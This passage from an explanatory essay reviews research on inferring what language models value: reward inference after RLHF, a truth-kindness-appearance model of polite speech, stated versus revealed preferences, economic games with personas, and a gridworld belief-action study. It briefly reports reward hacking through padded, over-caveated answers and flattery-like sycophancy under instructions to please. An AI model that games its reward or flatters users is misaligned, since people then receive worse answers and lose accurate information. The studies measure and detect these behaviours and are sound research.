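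The retraining test is good evidence that the inferred reward is usable, but weaker evidence that it is correct. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without fitting a separate reward, reproduced the original slightly more closely. Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards could lead to the same behaviour, and aim only to find one that explains the change.

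Other groups try to measure or reduce this ambiguity. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir did, and check that it narrows as they add evidence in rounds. The method also flags prompts on which the plausible rewards disagree. But a distribution over rewards of one assumed form will usually narrow as data accumulate, even if that form is wrong. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes a method that singles out failures instead of weighting every pair of answers equally.

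Inferring a model's reward can help detect reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways that don't make its answers better. Beigi and colleagues split the reward they inferred into features and looked for those that were unusually active in bad but high-scoring answers. For a model that had learned to write at length, they found 22 such features, which covered elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. But they needed labelled examples of the problem to find these features, so the method is less useful for a kind of hacking nobody has noticed.

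A training reward is also different from a goal. RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely, which is close to how a habit forms. The model might be comparing the likely effects of its answers, or it might just produce the kind of answer that scored well in training, the way the overtrained rats kept pressing the lever. An observer would infer the same reward in both cases, so telling them apart would take something like the devaluation test.

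### Truth, kindness and a bad cake

Someone who has just eaten a terrible cake may want to tell the baker the truth, spare the baker's feelings, and seem both honest and kind. Psychologists have a model of how people balance these aims:

value of a remark = a × information + b × kindness + c × appearance

Information is how well the listener can work out the speaker's true opinion, and kindness is how favourable the listener will think that opinion is. Appearance is how well the remark conveys the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The speaker chooses among remarks by the Boltzmann rule. When people try to be both informative and kind about a one-star cake, they tend to choose indirect remarks such as "not amazing".

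*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fitted this model to choices made by language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One number in it represents the image the speaker wants to project, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). In the original human study, this number was 0.37 for people trying to be kind and 0.49 for people trying to be informative. The same instructions moved the language models' numbers in the same directions, but much further.

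Language models that reasoned before answering scored about 0.2 higher than those that didn't. But reasoning may not be the cause, because the Google and OpenAI comparisons were between different models. When models were told to make someone feel good, the fitted weights were high for appearance and low for information and actual kindness. Murthy and colleagues had predicted that pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users.

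It is less clear whose values these weights describe. In one version of the task, the language model predicted what a human character would say about the cake. A model could predict this accurately from patterns in how people talk, without sharing the character's values. Murthy and colleagues also used versions in which the language model was the speaker or the speaker's assistant, but their main results average over all three versions. They acknowledge that truth, kindness and appearance may not be the aims that best describe a language model.

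They also followed two smaller open models, Qwen and Llama, through further training on human or synthetic feedback. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. Qwen continued to put more weight on information than Llama did, a fairly lasting difference, though it may be wrong to call it a difference in values.

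### Asking a model and watching it choose

Researchers can also ask a language model about its preferences directly. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) treat the principles a model gives in reply to general questions as its stated preferences, and its decisions in concrete scenarios as its revealed preferences.

How well a language model's stated preferences match its choices depends heavily on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models in *Mind the Gap*. When models could decline to state a preference but had to choose in the scenarios, the preferences they did state matched their choices much better than when they had to answer every question. When they could also decline to choose, the correlation fell to around zero or below, because so many responses were neutral.

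Research that relies on forced choices has a serious problem, because it will record a preference whether or not there is one. But a neutral answer is ambiguous too. Developers often train models not to take sides, so a model might stay neutral about an option it would reliably pick if it had to act. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated preferences into its instructions, but this did not reliably make its choices match them.

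### Three games with a partner

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether preferences measured in one setting predict behaviour in another. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each completed 15 preference-elicitation instruments, which are short choice tasks of the kind economists and psychologists use to measure preferences. Some involve dividing money with another person, and others giving up money for an environmental benefit.

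Each model also played three games, each lasting one to five rounds, with a partner whose rule of play was given in the prompt. Both players get 10 tokens a round and choose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, contributing lowers a player's own earnings but raises the pair's total. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their combined contribution is too small. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they draw on a shared stock whose returns fall as they take more and which collapses if they take too much. Every game also has an environmental outcome, which the prompt reports separately from the tokens.

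The researchers described a model's preferences with a single formula:

value = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome

The weights m, q and e describe how much money, equality and the environment matter relative to one another. The altruism parameter, a, is the partner's share of the weight on money. A negative q means the model prefers a larger gap.

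Choices in a game also depend on planning. In an invented public goods game, a player who contributes all 10 tokens gets 4 of them back, and the partner gets 9. In the second of two rounds, the partner copies what the player did in the first. Contributing in the first round therefore loses the player 6 tokens in that round and gains 9 in the next.

| Player | Value of contributing in round 1 | Value of contributing in round 2 |
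|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | +3 | −6 |
| Selfish, plans ahead but halves the value of later tokens | −1.5 | −6 |
| Selfish, considers only the current round | −6 | −6 |
| Values both payoffs equally, considers only the current round | +1.5 | +1.5 |

If the player contributes in the first round, an observer can't tell whether it is selfish and planning ahead or generous without planning ahead. The last round distinguishes the two, because there are no later rounds to plan for.

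Abels and colleagues therefore infer the preferences together with five features of the player's decision-making. Two are the familiar discount factor and β. The number ω is the probability that the player considers only the current round. A repetition bias makes the previous action more or less likely than its value would suggest. Finally, ε is the probability of a lapse, in which the player picks at random:

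P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action if planning ahead) + ω × P(action if planning one round)] + ε / number of actions

Suppose the selfish player in the example can contribute either everything or nothing, with no discounting, β = 5 and values measured in units of ten tokens. The player contributes in the first round with probability 0.82 when planning ahead and 0.05 when considering only that round. If ω is 0.25 and ε is 0.1, the overall probability of contributing is 0.61.

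### From the instruments to the games

With no instructions about what to value, all three language models had inferred preferences in the instruments that weighted the other person's payoff about as much as the model's own and weighted the environment heavily. In the games, inferred altruism was close to zero for every model, and the environment had much less weight.

The researchers then used the preferences measured by the instruments to predict play in the final round. In every game, every model ended up with more for itself than predicted. A short planning horizon can't explain this, since nothing comes after the final round.

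Abels and colleagues conclude that the instruments don't consistently predict how language models behave in such games. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the models' preferences changed. The partner in the games follows an announced rule, so a model might give less weight to tokens that go to what looks like a mechanism than to money that goes to a person. Some of the instruments also paid for real benefits, such as cancelling EU emission permits, while the games reported abstract environmental units, and a person could consistently care about the permits but not the units.

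To vary the preferences, the researchers wrote 24 personas, which are instructions to value, for example, only the environment or both players' payoffs equally. One was an instruction to value nothing, so only the other 23 had a target to compare with the inferred weights. The inferred weights correlated with these targets at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the instruments.

The personas' choices reflected their broad priorities better than the exact balance between them. Personas meant to give money a weight of one third averaged 0.47 in the games, and those meant to give it one half averaged 0.48. The purely environmental persona, with a target of 1, averaged 0.98 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. Protecting the shared stock can also raise a player's earnings, so choices in that last game may not separate the two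 motives well.

The fitted models also made useful predictions. In scenarios held out from the fitting, the full model predicted choices better than both a model that assumed near-perfect planning and a model that took each persona's instructions as the true preferences and fitted only the decision-making. A model fitted in one game and applied unchanged to another usually predicted choices at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the persona's intended preferences. Models fitted in the collective-risk dilemma transferred best.

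This is evidence of consistency across situations, but the language models had the same persona instructions in each game, so the consistency may have come from the instructions. Some departures from the instructions also recurred from game to game. The instructions alone can't explain these, though a particular interpretation of them could. The researchers used only one wording for each game and persona, so the study can't show whether the inferred preferences would stay the same if the text were paraphrased. A good fit also doesn't prove that the researchers separated preferences from decision-making correctly, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to language models as much as to people.

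The choices in the public goods game are harder to explain as a fixed routine because contributing helps the environment in some scenarios and harms it in others. A model that had learned to contribute whenever the prompt mentioned the environment would have done so in both, and its inferred environmental weight would have been low. The purely environmental persona's average weight was 0.88, which suggests that the language models were responding to the outcome. This resembles the devaluation test with the rats, except that the experimenters changed what the action led to rather than how much the agent valued the outcome.

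### A key, a door and a goal

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of a language model as it acts. The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, moved around a 9 by 9 text grid, where it had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole map but no record of earlier moves, reasoned in writing, and chose one of four directions. The researchers collected 200 runs, with 3,194 decisions in total.

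They used a simple form of maximum entropy IRL that assigns a value to each state and assumes the model tends to move to the neighbouring state it values most. The values depend on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They fitted one set of values to moves they forced the model to make before any reasoning, and another to the moves it made after reasoning.

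The inferred values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. The before and after figures aren't directly comparable, because the model's moves were much more unevenly spread across the four directions without reasoning.

In a control experiment on a different map, the same method predicted 45.4% of the language model's own moves, but 96.0% when the researchers replaced those moves with the best ones. This suggests that the activations weren't the problem, since they contained enough information to work out good moves, though the model often made other moves.

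The belief-action gap is meant to capture this kind of failure. The researchers trained small programs called probes to estimate from the activations where the model was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes' output is a probability for each possible state, which stands in for the model's belief. The gap is then:

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

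Both expectations use the decoded belief and the inferred values. For example, the belief might give a probability of 0.8 that the model is left of the door and 0.2 that it is below the door. Going right is worth 2 in the first position and 0 in the second, while going up is worth 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The expected value is then 1.6 for going right and 0.6 for going up, so the gap is 1.0 if the model goes up and zero if it goes right.

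The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. Okcu and colleagues interpret this as better agreement between actions and beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. The probes identified the model's exact position in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% after.

I think the less precise beliefs may explain part of the fall, because vague beliefs make actions closer in expected value. If the probabilities in the example were 0.6 and 0.4, both moves would have an expected value of 1.2, and the gap would be zero whichever one the model chose. The researchers also report a broader measure, which compares each action with the best one for each possible position and averages the differences. It fell only from 0.681 to 0.582, and from 0.700 to 0.670 on states the probes had not seen in training.

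A small gap wouldn't show that the model wanted to reach the goal, either. The researchers inferred the values from the model's own moves, so an agent that consistently headed for the wrong corner could also have a small gap. The prompt had set the task, and Okcu and colleagues use "belief" and "value" only as names for what they measured. The study is better evidence that a language model can fail to act on information it has. In three failures they examined, the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. Someone watching a person do this would probably conclude that the person hadn't seen the wall.

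### Replaying and editing a decision

The neighbour who walks to the far café on Tuesday remembers Monday's coffee, but a language model that starts with an empty conversation doesn't remember its last attempt. Researchers can therefore give it exactly the same choice many times. Abels and colleagues did this ten times for 100 scenarios in each game, which helped them estimate how noisy the choices were. The lack of memory also makes the standard assumption of a fixed policy much safer for a model than for a person, provided that nobody retrains the model in between.

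Researchers can also interrupt an agent's reasoning and force it to choose early. Okcu's group did this at many points in the reasoning behind 1,276 decisions. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the text. Later reasoning did not change the choice, so an observer who read only the final paragraphs might mistake a justification for the cause.

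They then combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the map only 0.13 to 0.17. They also added a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct. This always changed the model's choice when it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

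This shows that the choice depends heavily on the written reasoning. The model's goal may still be stable, because the inserted sentence could have changed only the model's belief about the route. Someone who wants to reach the door will also turn left if they come to believe that left is correct.

Editing the activations directly worked much less well. The researchers could estimate from them how settled the model's choice was, but pushing them towards a chosen move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations for the last 12 or so words and word fragments with those from another decision produced that decision's move at most 20.8% of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player showed why an observer might want to look inside an agent, but information that can be read from the activations doesn't necessarily control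 the action.

### One model, many agents

When we ask what a language model wants, we could mean the trained network or the network with a particular set of instructions. This ambiguity rarely arises with people. Abels and colleagues made the same network act as a selfish player or an environmentalist by changing a few sentences in its instructions. People also behave differently at work and at home, but in the cake experiment, instructions about what to aim for changed language models' behavior more than people's.

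This is a good reason not to generalise from one prompt to everything a model does. In Mahajan's results, even the way researchers recorded an answer could create or remove an apparent preference. But choices don't seem to depend only on wording, since models fitted in one game were of some use in another, and the difference between Qwen and Llama lasted through the same training.

The evidence for stable preferences is therefore strongest for a network together with its instructions, across tasks that present similar outcomes in similar ways, and much weaker for the network alone. Even without a persona, the three models in the games were consistently selfish towards a scripted partner but looked generous in the instruments. Nobody has yet tested whether telling them that the partner is a person would remove this difference.
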